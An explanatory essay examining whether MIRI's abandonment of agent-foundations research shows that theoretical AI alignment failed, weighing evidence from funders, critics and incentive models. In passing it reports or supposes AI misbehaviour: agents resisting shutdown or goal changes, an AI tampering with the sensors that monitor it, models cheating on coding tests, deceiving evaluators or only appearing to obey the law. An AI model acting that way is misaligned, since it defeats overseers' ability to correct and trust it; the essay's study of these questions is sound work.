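# Does the decline of agent-foundations research show that theoretical alignment failed?

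## Agent foundations and the argument from its decline

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Agent foundations approaches this problem through mathematical and conceptual work on idealised agents that are part of the world they act in. An agent is anything that forms beliefs, has goals and picks actions to suit them. Researchers hope to understand how an agent could reliably reason and keep its goals before anyone builds a very capable one. The approach is most closely associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that turned to alignment around 2003. Agent foundations' share of AI safety research has since fallen sharply, and MIRI closed its agent-foundations team in 2024. Some people take this as proof that the theoretical approach to alignment failed.

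### What agent foundations studies

Standard theories of rational choice put the agent outside its environment. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare this to playing a video game, where the player presses buttons, sees pixels, and never has to think about himself. The cleanest mathematical version is AIXI, an ideal agent described by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives shorter programs more weight (each extra bit of length halves the weight), and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Under some assumptions, it provably does reasonably well in all of those environments. But no computer can run AIXI, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI itself.

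A real machine, by contrast, is too small to hold a complete model of the world. The machine itself or something else can alter its parts, and its own decisions are part of the world it predicts. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "embedded".

The classic questions are older than that word. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out most of them and became MIRI's founding agenda. Decision theory asks which of an agent's available actions is best. The obvious method is to work out what would happen after each action and choose the one with the best result, but a deterministic program takes only one action, and it is unclear what "would happen" means for the others. If the program plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, ordinary causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and recommends betrayal,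 even though both programs must make the same move.

Logical uncertainty is the uncertainty of a reasoner who has all the relevant facts but not enough time to work out what follows from them. For example, someone may know exactly how a complicated machine works and still not know which chute the ball will come out of. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

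Another problem is how an AI that rewrites itself or builds a better AI can trust a successor smarter than itself. It cannot check every choice the successor will make in advance, because a successor whose choices it could foresee would not be smarter. Arguing from general principles is also hard, because Gödel's work on incompleteness keeps an agent that relies on formal proof from arguing that "it reasons as I do, and my reasoning is sound."

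Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction or shutdown without resisting or manipulating people. It does not arise by default, because an agent with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from changing that goal. A toy version of the challenge, called the shutdown problem, is to find preferences that make an agent switch off when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to press the button itself or to stop others from pressing it.

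The last question, which Soares and Fallenstein call ontology identification, is how to find human concepts inside a machine's model of the world. Suppose a designer wants an AI to make diamond, and defines diamond by its arrangement of atoms. If the machine models the world in terms of quantum physics, somebody has to say where in that model the atoms are. Locating "flourishing humans" in the model is presumably much harder than locating carbon.

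A puzzle from Demski and Garrabrant illustrates the work. A program that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Before acting, it searches for proofs about its options. If it proves that taking the 5 pays more than taking the 10, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. Suppose it found a proof of the sentence "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0". It would then take the 5, which would make the sentence true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever follows it. The program can therefore prove that the sentence is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, from 1955, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. So, given enough time to search, the program always finds a proof of the sentence and takes the smaller bill.

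### Theory and experiment

Agent foundations is one part of theoretical alignment, which is alignment work whose main product is definitions, theorems and proofs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), under Paul Christiano, has pursued another part, a search for "heuristic arguments" that would explain mathematically why a trained network behaves as it does. MIRI also had a second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, in which Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) asked what design principles would keep increasingly intelligent learning systems in line with their operators' interests. MIRI adopted the name "agent foundations" in July 2016, in an update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), to distinguish the older agenda from the new one.

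Empirical alignment research consists mainly of experiments on trained models. Researchers train a model on people's ratings of its answers and measure how its behaviour changes, or they try to work out what the parts of a network do.

The case for doing theory first was about safety. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that practice has often preceded theory, but argued that where a mistake could be catastrophic, good test results are not enough, and people need to know why a system will keep behaving well outside the test. They used chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe carefully argued that no mechanism could play it. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of moves. Nobody can search the whole tree, but without that description it is hard to say what a practical chess program is approximating.

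Agent-foundations research can be far removed from experiment. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) writes that he can hardly think of an experiment that would bear on his research, because the powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet and current models do not show the behaviour in question. A commenter on the essay objects that humans and today's models are both agents to some degree, and that a theory that explains nothing about either gives little reason for confidence about a third kind. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a survey of the field, the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner (2023) argues more bluntly that alignment is a machine-learning problem and that abstract work on decision theory will not solve it. He doubts ARC's proofs for much the same reason.

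These objections address the method directly, so their strength doesn't depend on whether agent foundations is growing or declining. The argument from decline is indirect because it uses what researchers and funders did as evidence about the value of the research.

### The argument

By its own account, MIRI made agent foundations its focus in 2013 and, between 2017 and 2020, moved its main effort to a new, engineering-heavy set of projects. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this newer push, from 2017, had "largely failed". In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. The agent foundations team left that June, which MIRI (2024) attributed to its founders' growing doubt that the work would produce significant results in time. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote shortly afterwards in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that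 he mainly expected to continue the same research.

What did people conclude from this? A researcher whom MIRI had once supported, commenting on Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), an essay on where the field went wrong, reported that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many took it to mean that every approach in that vein was doomed. The commenter did not share the conclusion. The steps that lead to it usually go unstated, but they seem to be these:

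1. Agent foundations' share of alignment research fell sharply.
2. Researchers and funders leave work that fails.
3. So agent foundations failed.
4. Agent foundations stands for theoretical alignment.
5. So theoretical alignment failed.

Lines 1, 2 and 4 are premises, and lines 3 and 5 follow from them, or are supposed to.

The step to line 3 has two gaps. Agent foundations' share of the field can fall without anybody leaving if the rest of the field grows. MIRI, for instance, kept its agent foundations team the same size through 2021 and 2022 and made no effort to expand it. Where nobody has left, premise 2 does not apply, and the argument needs a different premise about where newcomers and new funding go.

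The other gap is in the logic. "People leave work that fails" does not imply that work people have left must have failed, just as "people leave burning buildings" does not imply that an empty building is on fire. To reach line 3, the argument needs the premise that people leave *only* work that fails, which is a much stronger claim and surely false.

A weaker version of the argument assumes only that people are more likely to leave failing work than sound work, which would make their leaving some evidence of failure. The strength of that evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a failed programme declines divided by the probability that a sound one does. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of failed programmes decline. If 60 per cent of sound programmes in the same circumstances also decline, the ratio is 1.5, and someone who began at even odds should end up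 60 per cent confident of failure. If only 10 per cent of sound programmes decline, the ratio is 9 and that confidence should be 90 per cent. The strength of the argument therefore depends a good deal on how often sound theoretical work loses its people anyway in a field where many expect the technology to arrive soon.

Premise 4 is also ambiguous about why agent foundations represents theoretical alignment. If it was the best attempt anyone could make, its failure would count heavily against the other attempts. If it was only the best-known attempt, its failure is fairly weak evidence against ARC's work on trained networks, which starts from different objects and addresses different questions.

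### Three meanings of "failed"

"Failed" appears in three of the five lines, and the argument holds only if the word means the same thing in each, but it has at least three meanings here.

The strongest reason to say the programme failed would be a proof that what it sought cannot exist, or an argument that its question rests on a mistake. A misconceived programme is a dead end, meaning that it would not reach its stated aim even with ample time, people and money. Impossibility proofs do exist on a small scale. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2013 proof by Sawin and Demski that no computation can even approximate one attractive way of assigning starting probabilities to logical sentences. That ruled out one candidate but left the question of logical uncertainty open.

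A programme can also have produced little so far. This is a matter of record, but it is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds, because output depends on how much effort went in. Aschenbrenner, despite his doubts about theory, holds that slow progress on alignment to date is roughly zero evidence that the problem is intractable, since the same level and quality of effort would not have been enough to build GPT-4. "Zero" seems too strong, because years of work by able people must be some evidence. But his point about scale is a good one, and it also applies to agent foundations. A commenter on MIRI's strategy update guessed that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever formed an original line of attack on alignment.

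A programme can also fail by being unable to deliver in time. This depends on timelines, which are estimates of how long it will take AI to match or exceed human ability in all areas. The same research might be hopeless with five years to go and promising with fifty. Lateness is more than bad luck here, because Soares and Fallenstein argued that certain theoretical insights had to come before the systems they were for, so a theory that arrives afterwards fails by their own standard. But being late does not make the theory false, or useless to anyone who gets more time.

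People who argue from decline tend to conflate these. MIRI's stated reason for parting with the team was about time. The conclusion that the commenter on Wentworth's essay heard people draw, "doomed", is much closer to misconceived, and reaching it from MIRI's reason requires a further argument that the departures do not provide.

### Where the three views disagree

People who think the decline shows failure accept all three premises. They still have to say which kind of failure they mean.

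On a rival view, deadlines and incentives explain the decline, and premise 2 is false. People leave work for many reasons besides its failure, such as that it is slow, hard to show to a funder, or unlikely to be finished before it is needed. In Wentworth's version, a newcomer who correctly picks a hard problem sees that she is getting nowhere and moves on, while one who picks an easy problem has something to show and keeps his grant. Over time the field fills up with easy problems, whether or not they are the ones that matter, though Wentworth allows that they might be.

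The remaining view is that one programme ended while other theoretical alignment research continued. Someone who holds this view rejects premise 4 but can accept the other premises. They could grant that MIRI's agenda was misconceived from the start and still deny that this settles anything about ARC's proofs, or about mathematical work on agents that begins from different assumptions.

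## The view that the decline shows failure

People who read the decline as failure usually cite more than the number of researchers. They also point to who left, the lack of any use for the work on trained models, and how deep learning (the training of large neural networks on data) progressed. These kinds of evidence do not all support the same conclusion.

### The insiders' exit

The people who ran MIRI stopped working on agent foundations while the institute still had money. They had every reason to carry on, since they had chosen the problems, hired for them and staked their reputations on the approach. Their decision is harder to dismiss than the years of doubt from outsiders, who may have misunderstood the research. In a forum exchange after MIRI turned to advocacy, one commenter argued that its leaders had the experience and track record to judge such work. If they thought it no longer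 worth paying for, anyone proposing to fund similar research should take that into account.

MIRI's leaders knew more than almost anyone about how the mathematics was going, which is a good reason to take their exit seriously. But they had no such advantage in predicting when powerful AI would arrive, and their stated reason, that the work would not produce significant results soon enough, depended on both judgements. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that they had a 95 per cent chance of closing a misconceived programme and a 90 per cent chance of closing a sound one that needed twenty more years, because they expected powerful AI well before then. The closure would then be only about 1.06 times as likely if the programme was misconceived as if it was sound, which is very weak evidence that it was misconceived. The less time they thought they had, the closer that ratio would be to 1.

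The insiders didn't all agree either, since Demski left MIRI expecting to continue the same research. One person who replied to the forum commenter accepted that the work MIRI had funded probably wouldn't yield much, but was optimistic about newer mathematical programmes that MIRI's leaders had mostly not been following.

Stronger evidence for the failure view comes from a comment on the AI researcher Richard Ngo's retrospective on the field, *What just happened?* (2026). An early contributor to agent foundations wrote that it has little connection to aligning the AIs that companies are now developing. The contributor called it "only" an "extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and disliked seeing people oversell it. Short timelines can't explain this criticism, because it is about the field's relevance. However, it is one person's opinion, and it concerns current systems.

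### Doubts that came before the decline

Several critics reached their conclusions while MIRI was still committed to the programme, so they could not have been inferring failure from its decline.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that became the field's main funder, reviewed five results that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. Four concerned logical uncertainty, and the other concerned how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. The foundation recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers, and also asked its own technical advisers for reviews. The reviewers generally found the work nontrivial but unimpressive. An exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Kumar, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. The foundation compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate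 student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. It recommended a grant of $500,000 rather than the $1.5 million a year for two years that would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

The reviewers' judgement of quality is weaker evidence than it looks. MIRI had predicted that they probably wouldn't be impressed, even by real progress, without much more discussion than they had time for. If that was right, poor reviews were likely whether or not MIRI had made real progress. The foundation had also asked for a selection that favoured newer staff. No outside reviewer saw the fifth result, on "logical induction", which MIRI rated above its older work and had not yet written up. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

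The judgement of relevance has held up better. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years, and deep learning has since made substantial progress towards that. But their strong agreement applied only to that scenario, and the foundation called its broader conclusion, that the agenda had little potential compared with other research, particularly tentative.

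In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, or $1.25 million a year, which is not far below the sum it had turned down. But the money was for general support, so the increase does not by itself show that the foundation had changed its mind about the agenda.

The same year, Daniel Dewey, who led the foundation's work on technical AI safety, published his own assessment of what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", the attempt to describe completely and from first principles how an agent should reason and decide. He agreed that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic, but he doubted that such a description would ever apply to a real system. He had found no case in which anyone had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix its problems. He thought that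 if the mature theory was going to apply to advanced AI, some early results should already apply to existing AI.

Dewey gave about a 20 per cent chance that a mature theory would significantly help people who did little other alignment research build aligned AI. He lowered this to about 10 per cent because he expected another approach, training systems to reason from human examples and feedback, to leave little for the theory to add. He still wanted the work to continue at roughly its existing scale, because it might turn out to matter and few others would fund it. He called the assessment a snapshot of his beliefs and thought parts of it would very likely prove mistaken.

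Soares replied that he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a different way, much as Bayesian probability helps machine-learning researchers justify their methods without giving them a blueprint for a system. This standard is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because such influence is difficult to see from outside.

Ngo went further in 2018 and asked why anyone should expect an exact theory of intelligence. Physicists can define momentum with precise equations and prove things about it. Evolutionary fitness is just as important to biology, but nobody can write a simple equation for it in terms of an organism's basic traits, because it depends on the whole organism and its environment. Ngo used "realism about rationality" to mean the mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum than fitness. He was sceptical of it, partly because human minds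 and neural networks are so messy. This critique comes closer than the other two to calling the programme misconceived, because if no exact theory exists, more time would not help researchers find one.

Ngo has since changed his mind, "dramatically" by his own account, and now holds a view very close to the one he criticised. When a commenter on *What just happened?* argued that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, Ngo answered that physics and life had looked that way too, before Newton and Darwin. Natural selection is a simple and powerful theory even though nobody can calculate fitness from a list of traits, so intelligence could resemble fitness, as in the old analogy, and still have a useful theory. Anyone who counts the change of mind at MIRI as evidence should also count Ngo's, though his reversal does not prove that he was wrong in 2018.

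### A decade without use

The current version of Dewey's complaint is that, after several more years, developers still do not use any method from the agenda on trained models. The most detailed recent statement of the problem is a long anonymous comment from 2025 on Altair's *Agent foundations*. Altair had argued that what makes something an agent does not depend on what it is made of, so researchers can study agents almost entirely with mathematics. He also admitted that they weren't yet sure which mathematical objects were the right ones.

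The commenter replies that theorists have no way to find out which of their models are right. For every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, vastly more look similar and fail, and only observation can separate them. People remember the pure mathematics that later became useful and forget the much larger amount that didn't. The theory of computation, which theorists cite as a precedent, may be a rare example of an intuitive idea that turned out to have a neat formal definition. The commenter adds that researchers developed the main ideas of agent foundations well before deep learning became dominant.

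If this is right, the programme could be a dead end, since more time does little to help people who cannot detect their mistakes. Another commenter answered that thought or mathematics has sometimes come before experiments, as with Turing's machines and Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, and that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic replied that experiments later tested and repaired the successful theories.

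Theorists can find some mistakes without experiments. If a definition of rational choice leads a program to take $5 when it could have had $10, the definition is flawed. But this kind of check can't show whether any real system resembles the agent in the definition, and the critic seems right that today's models could provide at least a partial test of that.

The theory may still be usable even though it is not in use. MIRI's agenda was about systems that did not exist yet, so some delay was likely even if the work was sound. Another commenter on *What just happened?* notes that only MIRI and a few academics have come close to seriously attempting a physics-like theory of intelligence, a tiny effort compared with the work on deep learning. Dewey's point weakens these excuses, however. If future AI resembles today's, partial results should become useful along the way, and each year in which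 capable systems arrive and nobody finds a use for those results makes it less likely that the theory will apply.

### Deep learning and experiment

In 2023, Aschenbrenner argued from the history of deep learning. Almost all of the field's progress had been empirical, he wrote, often made through crude hacks and intuition, with little help from sophisticated theory. He expected researchers to align deep-learning systems in much the same way. He respected Christiano, but described ARC's work as an attempt to solve alignment with "galaxy-brained math proofs". His argument applies directly to every kind of theoretical alignment, so someone who accepts it doesn't need to assume that agent foundations is representative of the rest.

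But Aschenbrenner did not think the experimental work was on track either. Training models on people's ratings worked well at the time, but he expected it to stop working once models were better than people at the tasks being rated. In his example, a future model proposes a business plan with complicated actions and a lot of code, and the owner wants to know whether it would break any laws. No human can understand the plan well enough to tell. He favoured thinking conceptually about which methods might still work then, and testing them on current models.

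His example also shows where the induction is weak. Researchers could improve capabilities by experiment because they could see whether a change had worked. But if nobody can tell whether the plan is legal, a model that only appears to obey the law will score as well as one that does. Success at making systems more capable is therefore fairly weak evidence that the same methods will align systems too advanced for people to supervise, though this doesn't mean mathematics will succeed where experiment fails.

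Newer evidence from trained models is more encouraging. Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem increasingly looks solvable. He acknowledges worrying behaviour in early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on coding tests, and OpenAI's o1, which had high rates of deception in evaluations. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models are better aligned on several measures, but the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes.

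People can also be optimistic about current models and pessimistic about the next ones. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a document first written for colleagues at Anthropic, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned but still holds that the problem is hard and unsolved. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Leike similarly distinguishes a solvable problem from a solved one.

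One commenter on *What just happened?* was more confident, writing that events had "resoundingly vindicated" the outlook of Christiano and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, even if it was still subtly flawed. Ngo replied by separating a prediction from a research strategy. He agreed that the prediction had held up well, since it said ordinary machine learning could come close to human-level AI without any fundamental new understanding of intelligence. But he treated whether ordinary machine-learning research can also align such AI as a separate question, and he found praise for technical safety strange after a series of incidents in which AI systems had hacked on their own. He added that the commenter's best examples of progress were mathematical work that needed no hands-on contact with language models.

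Elsewhere in the same discussion, one commenter argued that engineering had to come first, because the steam engine preceded thermodynamics by more than a century. Someone pointed out in reply that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's research into heat. But Black was an experimenter, so the example supports theory that stays close to measurement. Aschenbrenner wanted roughly that kind of theory, and Altair finds it hard to imagine in his own subject.

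Of the three meanings of "failed", this evidence best supports the claim that the programme could not deliver in time. MIRI's stated reason supports this reading, as do the doubts of Open Philanthropy's advisers, which were strongest for the case where deep learning succeeded soon. The lack of applications also supports the charge that the programme has produced little of practical use so far. To show that it was misconceived, a critic would have to establish either that intelligence has no useful general theory or that theorists cannot find one without experiments.

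## The view that deadlines and incentives explain the decline

MIRI said it parted with its team because time was short. That can end a sound programme as easily as a misconceived one, and so might incentives. The fullest statement of the idea about incentives is *The Field of AI Alignment*, published in December 2024 by John Wentworth, who works on theory himself. He compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He thinks they pick easy problems over ones that might decide whether humanity survives. MIRI had similarly complained that January that the field mostly worked on side issues or assumed the central difficulties away.

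Wentworth takes this claim as given. He says a full case would run to hundreds of pages, so he links to his own earlier essays and one by Soares. Soares expects that when AI systems reach general intelligence, their abilities will carry over to new situations better than their alignment will, and he thinks current research neglects this. Someone who disagrees with both of them can still accept Wentworth's account of how researchers choose their problems, which is the part of his argument that bears on the decline.

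### Alice and Bob

Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees at a mid-tier university. Each joins a training programme or gets a short grant. Alice spends a few months on "eliciting latent knowledge", ARC's problem of getting a trained model to report what it knows even where people cannot check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Alice comes to understand much better why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some toy results and feels he is making progress, so he continues.

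If Alice had stayed, she might have kept going until she burned out, or her funders might have noticed that she had produced no results. Bob's funders can see his results but can't easily tell whether they make any difference to humanity's survival, so they reward the results themselves. This explanation doesn't require anyone to be lazy or dishonest.

An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a hundred people start on a hard problem and a hundred on an easy one, and nobody joins later. Each year 30 per cent of the people on the hard problem leave, as do 10 per cent of those on the easy one. After five years 17 people remain on the hard problem and 59 on the easy one, so the hard problem's share has fallen from 50 per cent to 22. With these departure rates, the share would fall by the same amount whether or not the hard problem was worth solving.

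Wentworth thinks AI companies make matters worse. He describes a hypothetical chief executive, "Sam", who wants to win the race to human-level AI and also needs a safety strategy. Sam consults "Eliezer", who thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, and "Paul", whose views might permit some racing if read loosely. All three names allude to real people in AI. Sam adopts Paul's view, and the version that spreads through his company is more favorable to racing than anything Paul believes. The company is selecting for a convenient conclusion, however difficult the research is. That would hurt agent foundations even if the mathematics was going well, because its best-known advocates were pessimists.

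Alice's problem came from ARC, though, and Wentworth says explicitly that theorists are not the only people who make progress on hard problems. His model is about slow work of any kind. It applies to agent foundations because the field takes a long time to produce anything a funder can see, as both its critics and defenders would agree.

### Flinching and recruitment

Newcomers also drift towards easy problems before any funder has judged them. Wentworth explains this with a third character, Carol, who has begun to study Alice's problem. She notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it. In extreme cases, nobody could then detect that something was wrong, so nobody could fix it by trial and error. She briefly wonders whether a solution could work without accurate sensors. Wentworth thinks she is now looking at the real problem for the first time, but she sees nowhere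 to start, and within seconds she flinches and goes back to something easier.

Her reasons come afterwards. She may say that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, that an easier version will still help a little, or that her work is for near-term AIs, which can then solve the harder problem. Most often, according to Wentworth, she doesn't think about it at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

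This is much harder to test than the story of Alice and Bob. Wentworth holds that a person who is flinching can always find another rationalisation, so nothing Carol says could show that she has a good reason. Yet people have defended at length the strategy of using near-term AIs to help align later ones. It may well be wrong, but showing that would take an argument about the strategy, not a guess about Carol's state of mind. One reviewer dismissed this part of the essay as "armchair psychologizing".

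Wentworth blames the flinching largely on recruitment. He believes most people have entered the field through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He says these clubs attract fairly ordinary science and engineering undergraduates, while the hard problems require roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc. He contrasts these students with the people at ILIAD, a theory conference, most of whom seemed to see ways to approach the problems. He proposes recruiting physicists and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

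The recruitment story looks like the weakest part of Wentworth's essay because its facts are shaky. Another reviewer says that he is wrong about the technical background of scholars at MATS, a training programme he mentions as a place where Alice and Bob might start. According to a reply giving the programme's perspective, only about 20 per cent of recent scholars were undergraduates, and about half of those it accepts are working professionals. Student groups came sixth on its list of where applicants had heard of the programme. But MATS is only one route into the field, and the selection model doesn't depend on the recruitment story, since a physicist with nothing to show for a grant would be in the same position as Alice.

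### Is it wrong to look where the light is?

The reviewer who disputed the claim about MATS also rejects the diagnosis, arguing that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability, meaning how easy it is to make progress on a problem. Suppose that solving a hard problem is worth 100 units and a year's work has a 1 per cent chance of solving it, while solving an easier problem is worth 10 units and a year's work has a 50 per cent chance. The year is then worth 1 unit on the hard problem and 5 on the easier one, so Bob has chosen well. If solving the easier problem is worth only 1 unit, his year is worth 0.5 and he should have joined Alice. Whether Bob chose well therefore depends on how much his results contribute to safety, which Wentworth declined to argue about.

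In an earlier comment, the same person described the opposite mistake. Theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, and Christiano once published a list of 27 points about his disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. Most people must therefore be wrong about some part of the problem, and a researcher who refuses to give up may spend years on a question that doesn't matter or an approach that can't work. The commenter guessed that such stubbornness had historically done about as much harm as streetlighting. If that is right, some of the people who left agent foundations were correcting an error, and the field would have been worse off if everyone had stayed.

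The reviewer also cites a remark by Leo Gao, another commenter, that in many fields most work is bad, partly because of bad incentives, and a few people do good work anyway. If bad incentives are that common, they can't easily explain a decline by themselves. Researchers already needed to impress funders in 2013, when MIRI turned to agent foundations. Since then, capable models have become available to experiment on, so researchers can choose from much more work that produces quick results. The pressure to show progress may be no stronger now, but it is much easier to give in to.

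Even people who share Wentworth's enthusiasm for theory have objected to the essay. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel helped organise ILIAD, which Wentworth holds up as an example of research going in the right direction. He shares some of Wentworth's concerns but thinks blanket dismissals of mainstream work are silly, and warns that sneering at everyone else makes theory harder to advocate. He thinks research on debate is vitally important, and expects that a well-grounded theory of deep learning will need a lot of experimental work. He also believes that mathematical research on alignment is neglected, tractable and possibly crucial, though he concedes that it may come too late or be unable to deliver what it promises.

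A more sympathetic reviewer liked the account of flinching but questioned the assumption that good research must start from the big problem and work backwards. The reviewer thinks that people with well-developed taste can also do great alignment work by following their curiosity, and that it may be better to treat alignment as a search for deep scientific understanding. Much of agent foundations is such a search, and a researcher working this way might have even less to show a funder than Alice does.

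### Too few attempts

If incentives keep people away from hard problems, few people will have tried to solve them, and their lack of success may not mean much. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update made this argument about alignment as a whole. The commenter guessed that 10 to 20 people had original lines of attack, and added that many of them shared the same basic concepts. The commenter thought the technical problem could still be solved within ten years, and that MIRI was too quick to infer from its own difficulties that further efforts were doomed.

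The failures are stronger evidence that alignment is insoluble if each attempt had a good chance of working. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that alignment is soluble and each independent attempt has a 5 per cent chance of solving it. There is then a 46 per cent chance that all fifteen attempts fail. If the problem is insoluble, they are certain to fail, so the likelihood ratio in favour of insolubility is about 2.2. If the fifteen people shared so many assumptions that they made only five independent attempts, the ratio drops to 1.3, which is very weak evidence. But if each attempt had a 20 per cent chance, fifteen independent failures would give a ratio of 28. The argument therefore requires that each attempt was unlikely to succeed, which may also discourage funders from supporting a sixteenth.

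The commenter's main example is the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through. The commenter writes that these physicists were so committed to absolute rest that they spent decades looking for the ether instead of discovering special relativity. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas but never took the last step, even after Einstein had published it. A problem that looks hopeless to everyone who shares a mistaken concept can be solved quickly by someone who doesn't share it.

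The history supports that much, but it fits poorly with the claim that too few people have tried, since nineteenth-century physics had many more than 20 original minds. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Woods and Ace hope that some new researcher is just a year away from the crucial insight. A commenter objects that a field's progress does not track the number of people in it. The ether example supports the commenter better, because physics lacked somebody willing to drop an assumption.

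Physicists didn't waste their time looking for the ether, either. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the Earth's motion through it and found none. While trying to reconcile the ether with results like theirs, Lorentz worked out mathematics that relativity later used. Altair's difficulty in thinking of a relevant experiment suggests that agent foundations has no obvious equivalent of Michelson and Morley's, so a mistaken assumption could survive longer in that field.

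MIRI's place in the analogy is also unclear. The commenter suspects that Yudkowsky's early writings, which shaped MIRI's outlook, got some key concepts wrong. If so, agent foundations may itself be the search for the ether, which would not have succeeded with any amount of extra time. The analogy is a good reason to fund people who start from different assumptions, as the commenter recommends, but not to think that MIRI's programme only needed longer.

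### What would count against the model

If Wentworth's selection model is right, a sound research programme loses people about as fast as an unsound one. This moves the likelihood ratio towards 1, which makes the decline weaker evidence against agent foundations. But the ratio can't fall below 1, because people also leave unsound programmes, such as the search for perpetual motion, for lack of progress. The model therefore gives no support to agent foundations itself.

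The ratio probably isn't exactly 1, either. A sound programme should eventually let somebody make progress, while a misconceived one may never do so, so it is more informative when able people leave after many years. Wentworth says that many people at ILIAD were not being driven out, because they were making progress. If skilled researchers stay when they can see a way forward, then their departure is some evidence that they couldn't see one.

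The selection model explains newcomers' choices fairly well, but it hardly explains why MIRI's leaders left the field, since they were not short of money. We need deadlines to explain that. The leaders' decision may then have influenced other people. According to another commenter on MIRI's update, the institute's "giving up" had severely demoralised young people who might have worked on the problem. If so, the leaders' exit partly caused later departures, and treating each departure as an independent judgement of the research counts some of the evidence twice.

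Testing the model requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on who stayed. If "easy" means "whatever people kept working on", no observation could contradict the model. Outside experts could rate each problem when newcomers choose it, and researchers could then track the newcomers for several years. If Wentworth is right, people should leave the hard problems more often, but most of the difference should disappear among those who had results to show. People with long, unconditional funding should also stay longer than people who rely on a series of short grants. If they leave just as quickly, pressure from funders doesn't explain much of the attrition. It would also count against the model if another equally slow line of theory grew under the same funders while agent foundations shrank, because slowness alone could not explain the difference.

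## The view that one programme ended and theory continued

In June 2026 researchers founded Sequent, a non-profit that will look for ways to be more confident that superhuman AI is safe. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 461* that they came from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and from Timaeus, a start-up that works on alignment theory. Sequent hopes to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, according to an announcement that the podcast *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* (2026) republished.

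This is a problem for premise 4 of the argument from decline, that agent foundations represents theoretical alignment. People who reject that premise think the argument mistakes one institute's programme for a whole approach. But a new organisation like Sequent shows only that people still back theory, not that the theory works. Those who refuse to infer failure from MIRI's exit can't consistently infer success from Sequent's arrival.

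### What continued

In the forum exchange about MIRI's turn to advocacy, the person who was optimistic about newer mathematical programmes thought it a mistake to generalise from MIRI's work to all of agent foundations, and named four lines of research:

- Natural abstractions is the hypothesis that different minds learning about the same world will arrive at many of the same concepts, such as "tree".
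- Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics that uses geometry to explain how a model learns when many settings of its parameters produce the same behaviour, as happens in neural networks.
- Computational mechanics, which comes from physics, works out the least that a system must remember about a process's past to predict its future as well as possible.
- Research on incomplete preferences studies agents that do not rank every pair of options, in the hope that such an agent would have no reason to resist shutdown.

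As far as this person knew, Yudkowsky and Soares had been following only natural abstractions. If so, their decision to stop funding MIRI's research was not a judgement on the other three.

The four lines belong to more than one field. Work on natural abstractions and incomplete preferences continues two problems from MIRI's founding agenda, respectively how to find human concepts in a machine's model of the world and how to make an agent switch off when asked. Singular learning theory and computational mechanics began outside alignment. In the discussion of his retrospective, Ngo seemed to credit them to ordinary learning theory. He was more willing to use the name "agent foundations" for mathematical work on groups of agents and on defining agents with causal diagrams.

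### What the theory was for

Whether agent foundations failed also depends on what people wanted from it. Some wanted a theory complete enough to build a safe AI from. Others wanted to clear up basic confusions about what agents are and how they reason. A third possible goal is to understand agents well enough to help align neural networks built by someone else.

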